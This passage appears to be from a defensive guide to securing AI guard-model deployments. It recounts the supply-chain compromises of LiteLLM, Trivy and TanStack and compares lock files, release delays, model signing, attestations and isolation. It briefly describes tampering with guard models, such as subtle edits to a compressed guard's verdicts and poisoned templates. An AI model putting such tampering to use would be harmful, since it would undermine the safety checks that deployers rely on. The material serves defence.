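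A deployer can't count on a project to be the first to notice that its packages have been compromised. InfoQ (2026) reports that TanStack learned of its compromise from outside researchers, not from its own alerts.

### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

The same group had already attacked LiteLLM in March through Trivy, a widely used scanner that looks for known flaws in software. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* describes how attackers took an access token from Trivy's release system. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

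On 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component for running the scanner on GitHub, to malicious code. The malware collected credentials, then let the scan run, so users saw nothing unusual.

LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its releases, installed the newest version of Trivy every time it ran. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that the pipeline neither fixed a version nor checked a hash. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), add two other causes. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which also held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read credentials it did not need.

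On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions looked for API keys, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. They differed in when the malicious code ran:

- In 1.82.7, it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway. A program that used LiteLLM only as a library was unaffected.
- Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, for any program. FutureSearch found that installing the package was enough to set it off.

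A company that had LiteLLM only because its guard framework required it was therefore at risk mainly from 1.82.8, while a company running the gateway was at risk from both versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

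The malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was discovered because a bug made it start copies of itself until an engineer's machine froze. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that the engineer, Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor when his machine ran out of memory. The plugin depended on LiteLLM and had pulled in 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after the upload (FutureSearch, 2026). Bots flooded the GitHub report about the problem with comments, and the attackers closed it from a maintainer's account.

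Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and FutureSearch gives 46. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and says the first report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. Its count of more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions is also consistent with a longer period, since FutureSearch counted 46,996 in the first 46 minutes. A deployer searching its records should use an even longer window, because LiteLLM tells users to check anything installed up to 16:00 UTC.

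PyPI estimates from the download rate that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations were taking the latest version. Many downloads come from automated builds, so the 119,000 downloads are not a count of victims.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its pipeline, started signing its Docker images and switched to short-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Attackers compromised it again on 21 October 2026. This time, LiteLLM acknowledges, its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0.

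The malicious LiteLLM v1.107.0 release resulted from a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it.

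Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the exposure on PyPI lasted from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Among other things, the malware took model provider keys from the gateway's database. The official Docker image, which had been the safe choice in March, was also affected. Tags such as `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to malicious images until 14:20 UTC.

LiteLLM made real improvements between the two attacks, but they didn't prevent the second one. A deployer therefore needs protection that still works when a project's own release process fails.

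### Exact versions, hashes and lock files

The simplest protection is to stop installing the latest version automatically. A deployer can pin guardrails-ai to version 0.10.0, but the installer would still choose versions for the other 27 packages and all their dependencies.

A lock file lists every package in the dependency tree with its exact version and a hash of its contents, and the installer refuses a file that doesn't match. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` produce one. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which many teams use for this purpose, is not a lock file because it contains no hashes.

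A lock file made before the attacks would have protected its owner in March, May and October. LangWatch, a company that uses LiteLLM, says no customers were affected in March because of its lock files (Rogerio, 2026, *A Note on the LiteLLM Vulnerability*). This is the company's own account, but FutureSearch's data also suggest that lock files helped. Downloads of safe versions during the attack came disproportionately through uv, which FutureSearch attributes to lock files.

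The protection lapses whenever someone updates the lock file, because a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, and the file may already have been malicious. A developer who updated a lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March could have recorded version 1.82.8 with its correct hash, and every later build would have installed that version. StepSecurity found that 1.82.8 even listed its malicious file, with a valid hash, in the package's own inventory.

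Hashes would have added little protection beyond exact version numbers in the Guardrails AI and LiteLLM cases, because the attackers published new versions and didn't change the old ones. Hashes are still worth having because in the Trivy case, projects that referenced trivy-action by version tag received malicious code under a version they had used before. Pinning the commit's hash would have kept them on the original code.

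Lock files also don't carry over to projects that install a package. The maintainers of a guard framework may build and test it with a lock file, but someone who installs the framework gets whatever dependency versions its published ranges allow, so each deployer has to make their own lock file.

### Waiting a day before installing new releases

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. A lock file is weakest when a developer updates it, and a waiting period limits that update to versions that other people have had time to examine. Both uv and recent versions of pip can apply a waiting period to every installation on a machine.

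The table applies a 24-hour waiting period to hypothetical deployers on 24 March. Times are in UTC and are based on PyPI's figure for the exposure, which means the quarantine began at about 13:11.

| What the deployer does | Without a waiting period | With a 24-hour waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds its gateway at 10:45, with no fixed versions | Gets 1.82.7, which runs when the gateway starts | Spared |
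| Rebuilds a guard service that needs LiteLLM at 12:30, with no fixed versions | Gets 1.82.8, which runs at once | Spared |
| Rebuilds at 11:00 from last week's lock file | Safe | Safe |
| Updates its lock file at 11:00 and deploys that afternoon | Gets 1.82.8 on the developer's machine, and perhaps in production | Spared |
| Starts a plugin on a laptop at 10:58, and the plugin fetches LiteLLM | Gets 1.82.8 | Spared only if the setting covers the laptop |
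| Turns the waiting period off at 11:00 to get an urgent fix | Gets 1.82.8 | Not spared |

A deployer that waited 24 hours before installing a new release could not have installed 1.82.7 before 10:39 on 25 March. Snyk dates the version's deletion to 15:27 on 24 March, about 19 hours earlier. In the other cases, the margin was about 22 hours. Researchers identified the malicious Guardrails AI release about two hours after it was published, and LiteLLM 1.107.0 left PyPI about two hours after its publication.

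Even a four-hour delay would have been enough for the attacks on PyPI, where the longest exposure was 3 hours and 42 minutes, for telnyx, another package that attackers compromised in March. But all of these packages were popular or part of a large campaign, and people noticed the attacks quickly. PyPI uses a three-day delay as its example, which gives people more time to notice a quieter attack.

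Waiting to install a new release only helps if somebody else examines it first. McMahon discovered the March attack because his machine installed 1.82.8 within minutes. If every user had waited a day, he might have discovered it a day later, just as everyone began to install it. Security companies reduce this problem by scanning new packages as they appear. Researchers reported the Guardrails AI release, and trusted reporters' warnings about telnyx triggered an automatic quarantine. For now, these scans and the many people who still install the latest version give a deployer who waits enough warning.

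The settings in pip and uv cover only Python packages, so in October a deployer with a strict waiting period could still have fetched the malicious gateway through the Docker tag `latest`. Deployers who use Docker should pin the image by its hash and apply the same delay to new images.

### When a security fix can't wait

Sometimes the newest release fixes a flaw that attackers can already use. In the spring, LiteLLM fixed a flaw in how its gateway checked API keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and the remedy was to install a newer version. A deployer that waits a day before installing new releases would have stayed exposed for that extra day if it had learned of the flaw when the fix came out. But LiteLLM published the fix before the advisory, so part of the wait may already have passed by the time deployers learned of the flaw.

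That extra day matters more than it used to. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. It has responded with a private registry, which gives organisations with access fixes for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. Everyone else learns of these flaws when the patch becomes public and can only start upgrading then.

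How urgently a deployer needs a fix depends on its setup. LiteLLM 1.83.0 fixed three serious flaws. Two could be used only by someone who already had a valid key for the gateway, and the third affected only deployers who had turned on an optional login method. A company whose gateway only its staff could reach could reasonably have waited a day to upgrade, but one with that login method on and a gateway open to the internet should have upgraded immediately.

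A sensible rule is to wait by default and make exceptions for named fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already skip the waiting period for security updates. When a person makes an exception, it should cover one exact version of one package, and the waiting period should still apply to the rest of the dependency tree. The exception should be based on an advisory that someone outside the project has reviewed, because the attackers who controlled a maintainer's account in March could have announced an urgent security fix in LiteLLM's name.

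A framework's version limits can delay fixes far longer than a waiting period does. Guardrails AI 0.10.0 accepts only LiteLLM versions below 1.82.6. This limit excludes both malicious March versions and may be a response to the attack, since the release came ten days later. But it also excludes every version with the fixes just described. Similarly, the framework's optional Hugging Face feature requires transformers below version 5, which excludes the release that fixed the configuration-file flaw. A deployer that uses both Guardrails AI and the LiteLLM gateway should install them in separate environments so that the gateway can be updated.

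### An internal mirror

A large company can enforce these rules centrally with an internal mirror, its own store of approved packages. Developers and servers install from the mirror instead of PyPI, so nobody has to remember to set up pip correctly. Cloudsmith, which sells such a service, suggests holding new versions back for 7 to 14 days.

A mirror with that rule would have kept out the malicious versions of both Guardrails AI and LiteLLM. Without it, a mirror that passes on whatever PyPI offers would have delivered them, and could have kept delivering them after PyPI removed the originals, because mirrors keep copies. The tools pip and uv also keep copies, so FutureSearch advises users to search those tools' caches for the malicious file. Mirror operators need a quick way to delete a bad version.

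Developers can bypass a mirror by installing directly from PyPI. Cloudsmith suggests making the build pipeline use the mirror too, so that a bad package on a laptop doesn't reach production. This wouldn't protect the laptop, which often holds credentials for production systems. With LiteLLM 1.82.8, the theft happened on the machine that installed the package. To get the full benefit of a mirror, a company has to block direct access to PyPI from its network.

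For a team with one guard and a few developers, a lock file and a waiting period give most of the protection of a mirror with much less work. A mirror also keeps a good version available if PyPI quarantines the whole project.

### Installing fewer packages

A package can't harm a deployer that doesn't install it. The attack on Mistral's mistralai package in May didn't affect LiteLLM because LiteLLM didn't depend on the package. It sends requests directly to Mistral's service using a general-purpose web library.

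Deployers can install fewer packages by writing simple parts of a guard's code themselves. Someone who only wants to run Llama Guard can load it with transformers and write the few lines that interpret its answer. A framework is more useful to a team that combines many checks, but some of its packages are still easy to replace. For example, PyPI lists separate Guardrails AI packages that check whether a text is all in capitals, fits on one line or contains exactly two words. A programmer can write each of these checks in a line of Python.

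A deployer that doesn't use Guardrails AI's optional database or Hugging Face features can also leave out the packages those features require.

Dropping packages would have helped companies that had LiteLLM in their systems without using it, but not those that needed its gateway. Code that a team writes to replace a package can also have flaws, and no outside researcher will be looking for them. So it makes sense to drop packages that do little and keep those that do something difficult.

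### Code that arrives outside the lock file

A lock file covers only what the package installer fetches, and some guard frameworks download more than that. In versions of Guardrails AI up to 0.6.7, the command for installing a validator fetched a description of it from the company's site, the Guardrails Hub, and then ran a script named in that description. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) lists this as a critical flaw, because anyone able to publish a malicious validator on the Hub could run code on the machines of people who installed it.

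By July 2026, Guardrails AI had 76 projects on PyPI, most of them validators. A deployer can now put these validators in a lock file like any other package. Deployers using version 0.6.7 or earlier should upgrade, and those on newer versions should install validators from PyPI where possible.

The validators on PyPI include wrappers for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but the weights of such models normally come from a model hub. A lock file can therefore fix the wrapper's version without fixing the model's. The ONNX file in the proposal for NVIDIA's jailbreak detector, for example, was unpinned. The deployer has to pin the model separately, by commit or by hash.

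A deployer can test for downloads that nobody has listed by installing the guard from its lock file on a clean machine, adding the approved model files, disconnecting the machine from the internet and running a few prompts through every check it plans to use. If something fails because it can't reach a server, the error usually shows what the guard was trying to fetch. The deployer can then add that file to its approved copies or turn off the feature that needs it.

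## Verifying signatures and build records

A lock file or a pinned commit keeps a deployer on the same files from one installation to the next, but it doesn't show that those files came from the publisher. Signatures and build records can supply that evidence, as Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days*. NVIDIA and IBM now sign many of their models, but deployers usually have to check the signatures by hand. Build records also have limits, since attackers published malicious packages with valid ones in May 2026.

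### How model signing works

Model signing rests on hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) set it out in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The process works like this:

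1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the files' paths and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, using either a private key that the publisher keeps or a short-lived certificate tied to a verified identity, such as a company email address.
4. If the publisher uses the identity method, the tool also records the signature in a public log.
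5. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
6. Before loading the model, the deployer's tool computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature came from the expected key or identity.

The identity method comes from Sigstore, an open-source project also used for ordinary software. A company that signs every release with the same private key has to guard that key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in the company's name. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs with a temporary key and then discards the key. A public log records when the signature was made, so users can confirm that the certificate was valid at the time. The publisher can also search the log for signatures made in its name without its permission, but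 these go unnoticed unless someone checks.

The deployer has to specify whose signature it expects. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a fake model with their own identity, and a check that accepts any valid signature would pass it. For its Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM tells users to require the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com`, confirmed by IBM's login service. The deployer should take these details from the publisher's website, not from the repository, where an impostor could have changed them.

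### What one changed file does to the check

Take an invented guard whose repository has three files. The publisher signs a manifest of all three, and some weeks later a deployer checks its copy:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the deployer's machine |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| `config.json` | 05ab… | 05ab… |
| `modeling_guard.py` | e94d… | 31f7… |

If someone adds a line to the Python file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the check fails. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest, and only the publisher can make a new signature.

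If the publisher had signed only the weights, the check would have passed because the weights are unchanged, and the deployer would have run the attacker's line while loading the model. An edit to the configuration file or the chat template would pass in the same way. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes partial signing as common and whole-release signing as rare on open hubs, where people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable. Signing the whole release, and checking it when the model runs, blocks the attack that the paper studies.

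Verification should also catch added files, because a tool that ignored files not listed in the manifest would let an added script through. IBM asks users to make sure, before they run the check, that nobody has added, removed or modified any file, and its command skips only git's bookkeeping files.

Even a complete manifest covers only one folder. If `config.json` pointed to Python code in a second repository, as it does for the Salesforce model described earlier, the library would fetch code that the signed manifest doesn't cover. The manifest also doesn't cover the packages that the guard needs. A deployer can cover the second repository's code by copying its files into the same folder, changing the configuration to point there, and making their own manifest.

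The check also has to come before loading, because loading runs the publisher's code. The deployer should download the files to a folder without loading them, verify them, and then load the model from that same folder.

### Which guard publishers sign

NVIDIA has the broadest signing policy. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its own model hub, since March 2025. Signed models have a badge on their pages. Because the policy concerns the catalogue, a deployer who downloads an NVIDIA guard from Hugging Face should check for a signature there rather than assume one.

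The catalogue also includes NVIDIA's editions of other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature on one of these is NVIDIA's, not the original developer's, and shows that NVIDIA published that copy.

IBM has signed its Granite language models since Granite 4.0 in October 2025, according to *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025). IBM also publishes the Granite Guardian family of guard models. *Granite trust, safety and security*, also from IBM, mentions signatures only for the language models, so deployers should check whether the Guardian repository they use has a signature file.

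IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns of changes that could break existing checks. With Granite 5.0, for example, IBM moved from Sigstore to a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, so an automated check written for Granite 4.2 would need rewriting. DigiCert issues certificates to many organisations, so a chain that leads to it doesn't by itself identify IBM as the signer. Somebody has to compare the fingerprints shown during the check with the three that IBM lists, all of which must appear.

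OpenAI's repository for Privacy Filter, the model that attackers imitated in May, includes a signature. About four months after Qwen uploaded its guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, the file list showed weights, configuration files and two Python files, but no signature. This is unfortunate because a deployer would most want to trace the Python files, about 40 kB in all, to their author.

For Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, deployers can again check the file list for a signature. Google engineers helped write the OMS standard, but that is not evidence that Google has signed any particular copy of ShieldGemma. If neither the repository nor the publisher's site has a signature file, the deployer should treat the model as unsigned and rely on the other checks.

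### Who checks the signatures

Google (2023) wanted machine-learning frameworks to check signatures whenever they loaded a model, and hubs to put a badge on signed models. The hubs have made some progress. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a badge. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said in an interview for its *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has been adding signatures to the upload process and checking them on its own servers.

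Hugging Face's file list for IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* includes an 11.1 kB signature file, `model.sig`, but doesn't show whether the signature is valid. The word "verified" beside the latest commit, at the top of the list, doesn't indicate whether the publisher signed the model. The same word appears beside the latest commit of Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, which has no signature file.

The loading libraries are further behind. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks in PyTorch and similar frameworks as a future possibility. The steps Hugging Face lists for `from_pretrained` don't include a signature check. Unless the deployer has added one, a guard with a bad signature will normally load just like one with a good signature.

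Companies that run many models on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across a group of servers, can automate signature checks. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes an add-on from the Sigstore project that verifies a model's signature before the program using it starts. Red Hat includes the add-on in one of its products. The add-on acts only on programs labelled for checking, so a guard without the label starts unchecked. According to the paper, enforcement at the point of download is otherwise manual.

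Verifying a signature can take a lot of manual work, even with NVIDIA's own serving software, NIM. NIM packages a model with everything needed to run it and automatically compares downloaded files with known checksums, which catches damaged downloads. Users must check the signature separately. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells them to find out which version of the model the container uses, download that version again, fetch the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the checking tool. These steps verify the new download, not the files inside the running container, so a careful deployer would compare the two or have the container use the verified copy.

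Users who follow the instructions download the certificate from the same NVIDIA service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Saving the certificate once and using the saved copy for later checks makes this much harder.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these exact files. It is not evidence that the code is safe or that the signer means well. A publisher can sign a Python file that downloads an unpinned program, and the signature will still be valid.

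Checking a signature also doesn't reveal tampering that happened before signing. Google (2025) recommends checking a model when it is uploaded to a hub, when someone chooses it for an application and before anyone trains it further, but notes that these checks assume a training system free of intruders. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering models saved partway through. Signatures on the finished models would still have been valid.

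A signature doesn't show where a copy was downloaded from or whether it is current. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file has the same Sigstore signature wherever someone uploads it. A company that keeps its own mirror can therefore still use the original signature. But an attacker who controls a download site can offer an old release with a known weakness, and its signature will still pass. The deployer has to decide which version it wants as well as whose signature it accepts.

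The checking tools can also have flaws. *No, not RSA-2048*, from the software security company Chainguard, describes one in Sigstore that let an attacker with a single stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely, although the certificates should expire after ten minutes. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, and the public advisory followed on 3 December. The OMS signing tool relies on Sigstore's Python library, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, and that library is among those that needed the fix. Deployers who check models this way should update the library.

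An earlier flaw affected Cosign, a tool that many projects use to sign and check containers. Debian's *CVE-2026-22703* records that Cosign, before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, could accept a signature whose public log entry belonged to something else. An attacker still needed a stolen key or identity, but could then sign without leaving a matching entry for the real owner to find.

### Build records for packages

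Package registries have gone further than model hubs in recording where files come from. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, for example about who uploaded it or how it was built. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) compares the main registries and finds that they record different things.

PyPI has supported attestations since November 2024. Each one records which approved release job uploaded a file. The standard publishing tool for GitHub creates them by default for projects that use trusted publishing, in which an automated release job receives a short-lived credential instead of using a stored password. On npm, attestations also include the source repository, commit and build job, so an investigator can trace a package back to the code that supposedly produced it.

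In December 2024, attackers published two batches of malicious releases of image-recognition software made by Ultralytics. The first batch came out of the project's real release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded the later batch with a stolen token and without attestations. A deployer that refused any Ultralytics release without an attestation would have avoided the later batch but installed the first. The difference also helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

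A missing attestation is a warning sign only if the project normally publishes them. Even then, the attestation may appear later, because PyPI lets projects add one after uploading a file. An attestation stored on PyPI has no effect unless a program checks it, so deployers should find out whether their installer does.

### SLSA's build levels

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading build systems, with three levels:

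| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the publisher built the package | Mistakes, but not forgery |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service that signs the record | An impostor who claims to have built the package from the real project's source |
| Build L3 | Builds that can't affect one another or reach the signing credentials | Malicious code in one build that tries to alter another or forge its record |

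Some papers, including *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, still describe an earlier version with four levels, so "Level 3" can mean different things in different documents.

At L2, a deployer has to trust everyone who can influence the project's build, because their code runs close to the system that makes the record. At L3, the deployer trusts the build service to keep that code separate from that system. On GitHub, a project can reach L3 by running its build through a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing its own. The deployer then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

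### Malicious releases with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, the day of the malicious Guardrails AI release, attackers in the same campaign published 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages on npm, all with valid attestations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this was possible.

An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and one of the project's automated jobs ran it with access an outsider should not have. The code planted malicious files in a cache that TanStack's jobs shared. When the real release job later used that cache, the malicious code took the job's temporary identity and published packages with it. The attestations on those packages gave the correct repository, release job and branch, and nothing distinguished them from the attestations on legitimate releases.

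A deployer who verified every signature could still have installed the malware. A stricter rule that accepted only packages from TanStack's usual build job would also have allowed these releases, because they came from that job.

The SLSA project disputes several news reports that the packages had met Build L3, because npm's built-in attestations reach only L2. L3 forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and the project argues that a service meeting this requirement would have stopped the attack. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its argument is sound on this point because the attack did depend on the shared cache. It also concedes that its levels don't cover the original mistake, running an outsider's code with too much access, which can lead to other attacks.

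The best warning sign, which was outside the attestations, was that both release jobs that published malware had failed. They failed because TanStack's own tests caught a problem, but by then the packages were already public. Ordinary tools for checking attestations don't check whether the job succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have detected the attack within minutes. The project was in the best position to set up such an alert, and most deployers would never have thought of it.

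Independent rebuilding would also have helped. If someone else builds the same source code on separate machines, a poisoned cache at the original project can't affect the result, so a difference between the two packages exposes the tampering. Rebuilding takes considerable effort and would not have exposed malicious code in the source itself. To address that risk, the current version of SLSA adds records of how each change entered the source code, including whether anyone reviewed it.

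LiteLLM's October compromise followed the same pattern, so deployers should apply the waiting period to new releases even when a package's attestation passes every check.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored in perhaps four bits instead of sixteen. Often, someone other than the original publisher made the copy. Compression changes every weight file, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature shows only who made it, not that it is faithful to the original.

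In principle, a deployer could repeat the compression and check whether the result matches exactly. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable files. The original inputs were available for 148 of these, but no publisher had recorded the full build environment needed to repeat the compression, such as the compiler and its settings. GGUF has no field for this information. By comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages exactly.

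The zero measures what publishers disclose, and the models may well be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories with better documentation, but could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, seven of eight compressed files matched exactly on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. Five matched on Arm processors. One compiler setting removed the differences between the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so it looks like the makers of compression software could largely fix this problem.

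Until then, accepting a copy because it is nearly identical to the deployer's own risks missing a small, deliberate edit. Liu and Tsai found that a statistical comparison could detect random tampering above a certain amount but missed an edit of this kind. Such an edit is more worrying in a guard than random tampering, since an attacker might want to change only the guard's verdicts on one subject.

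A deployer who needs a smaller guard can verify the signed original and compress it in-house instead of relying on a stranger's compressed file. This takes some computing time, and the deployer has to test that the smaller guard still gives the right verdicts. It also lets the deployer use the original chat template. If the deployer's compressed file exactly matched the stranger's, the original weights could still contain a hidden weakness, because compressing the original correctly would reproduce it in both files.

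### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models. A useful bill for NVIDIA's jailbreak detector would include the ONNX classifier and its hash, the Snowflake embedding model and its commit, the Python files that run during loading, and every installed package with its version.

In a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the bill-of-materials formats CycloneDX and SPDX can document a model's history but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. A deployer should generate the bill of materials from the files it has installed, rather than just file the one the publisher supplies.

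A bill of materials is mainly useful after an incident. On 24 March, a company with 30 internal services needed to know quickly which of them contained LiteLLM, whether directly or as a dependency of something else. If each service has a current bill, one search can answer that, and nobody has to inspect 30 machines. Maruseac hopes to do the same for models with GUAC, a tool that collects bills and attestations and maps how components depend on one another. If a dataset proved bad, GUAC could list every model trained on it. This requires publishers to sign records of their training data, which few do today.

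The signing format is not ready for that either. An OMS file can hold only one statement, so a model would need separate files for statements about its training, testing and compression. Version 2 will combine them, but Maruseac's group had not settled on a format by July, partly because the simplest design would let anyone delete one statement without affecting the others.

### Pinning compared with signing

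Pinning a reviewed commit costs almost nothing and works for every publisher, including a researcher who has never heard of OMS. A signature depends on the publisher's cooperation. The two protect against different problems:

| What goes wrong | Pinned commit, reviewed and stored with hashes | Publisher's signature over every file |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads altered files to the publisher's account | The deployer stays on the old files | The check fails, unless the thief can also sign |
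| The deployer's first download is an impostor's copy | The deployer pins the fake, unless the review exposes it | The check fails if the deployer requires the real publisher's identity |
| Someone alters the files in the deployer's storage | Comparing the hashes again reveals it | Checking the signature again reveals it |
| An attacker takes over the publisher's build and signing system | The deployer stays on the old files until the next update | The malicious release passes |
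| The publisher's own code is unsafe | The review may find the problem | The unsafe code passes |

For a guard that rarely changes, pinning provides most of the protection. A signature is most useful at the first download and at each update, when the deployer has no earlier hash of the new files to compare with. If the publisher signs the whole repository, checking the signature at those times is worth the few minutes it takes. Requiring such a signature from every publisher would rule out guards such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, and a link from the publisher's own site and a careful review can partly replace it.

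A deployer can also sign an unsigned guard without the publisher's help. After reviewing the files, it signs the approved folder using the OMS tool and its own key, then sets its servers to load only guards with that signature. The signature shows that the deployer approved these exact files, including the Python code and the template. The deployer has to keep the key off the servers that run the guard, or an intruder there could use it to sign altered files.

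## Isolating a guard that has to run its publisher's code

Isolation limits the damage from hostile code that gets past review and signature checks. Even a careful reviewer can miss something, and a valid signature doesn't make a file safe. To isolate a guard, the deployer runs it where its code can't reach files, credentials or networks it doesn't need. This matters most for a guard that depends on its publisher's code, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, unless the deployer can find or make a version in a format that doesn't need that code.

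### What a guard can do without

A guard takes text from the application and returns a label or a few numbers. For this it needs only memory, a processor or GPU, and read access to its own files and the installed Python packages. NVIDIA's jailbreak detector can run this way. In a sample configuration from NVIDIA, the detector runs as a separate service, and the application sends each prompt to it at a web address on the same machine.

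Most programs start with far more than that. A Python process on a server can normally read every file that its user account can read and connect to any address on the internet. A guard can do without most of these permissions:

| Permission | Why the guard doesn't need it | What hostile code could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound connections | The application opens the connection, and the verdict travels back as the reply | Send out customers' text or fetch more code |
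| Credentials | Classifying text requires no login | Use the company's model accounts, cloud storage or source code |
| Write access to its own files | The weights and code don't change while the guard runs | Make a change that survives a restart |
| Other programs' files and memory | The text arrives with the request | Read keys and conversations from the application |
| Administrator rights | Reading files and doing arithmetic require none | Break out of a container more easily |

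A guard with no keys in its configuration may still have access to three kinds of credentials that are easy to overlook, and the deployer has to remove each one. Cloud servers usually have a metadata service, an internal address from which programs on the machine can request temporary credentials. Kubernetes normally gives each program it runs a token for the cluster. A program also inherits the environment variables of whatever started it, and those often include API keys.

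The rule against writing data has a few exceptions, because some libraries save temporary files, such as code compiled for a particular GPU. A small temporary folder that the system empties at every restart is enough for these files. The application can keep the log of verdicts, so the guard needs no access to the company's logging system.

Removing network access also makes an attack easier to notice. An ordinary web server makes so many connections that one more to an unknown address may not stand out. An isolated guard should never make any, so a single refused connection is good reason to alert someone. The block should also cover name lookups.

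### Downloading the guard in a separate step

The usual `from_pretrained` call both downloads and loads a model, so the program running the publisher's code also has internet access and perhaps a token for the hub. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect Deployment*, an older quick start, passes the customer's key for NVIDIA's catalogue into the running container, along with access to every GPU on the machine. The sample command for RavenGuard passes in a Hugging Face token in the same way. These credentials are presumably there so that the container can fetch the model when it starts, but they stay in the container afterwards, where any code can read them.

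A deployer can avoid this by splitting the work into four jobs:

1. A download job fetches the approved commit of the guard, and of any second repository that supplies its code. This job has internet access and a hub token if it needs one, but it never loads the model and never sees customers' text.
2. A checking job compares the files with the approved hashes or signature, then copies them to storage that the guard can read but not change.
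3. A build job installs the Python packages from the lock file. It should hold no production credentials either, because installing a package can be enough to run hostile code, as it was with LiteLLM 1.82.8.
4. The guard starts from the finished copy, with no route to the internet.

Hugging Face's libraries have an offline mode that stops their own downloads, but repository code can still open a connection itself. The deployer therefore has to block the network from outside the guard, where the guard's code can't undo the block.

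The separate download also lets the guard restart while the hub is down, but it adds a set of jobs that someone has to maintain.

### Four kinds of isolation

The deployer also has to choose what separates the guard from everything else on the machine. The main options, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Method | What separates the guard | What hostile code can still attack | Cost | With a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
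| Separate process with its own user account | The operating system's rules on files and memory | The kernel, the network unless blocked, and files open to every account | Almost none | Works as usual |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, which it shares with the host | Little extra computing, but an image and settings to maintain | Exposes the host's GPU driver |
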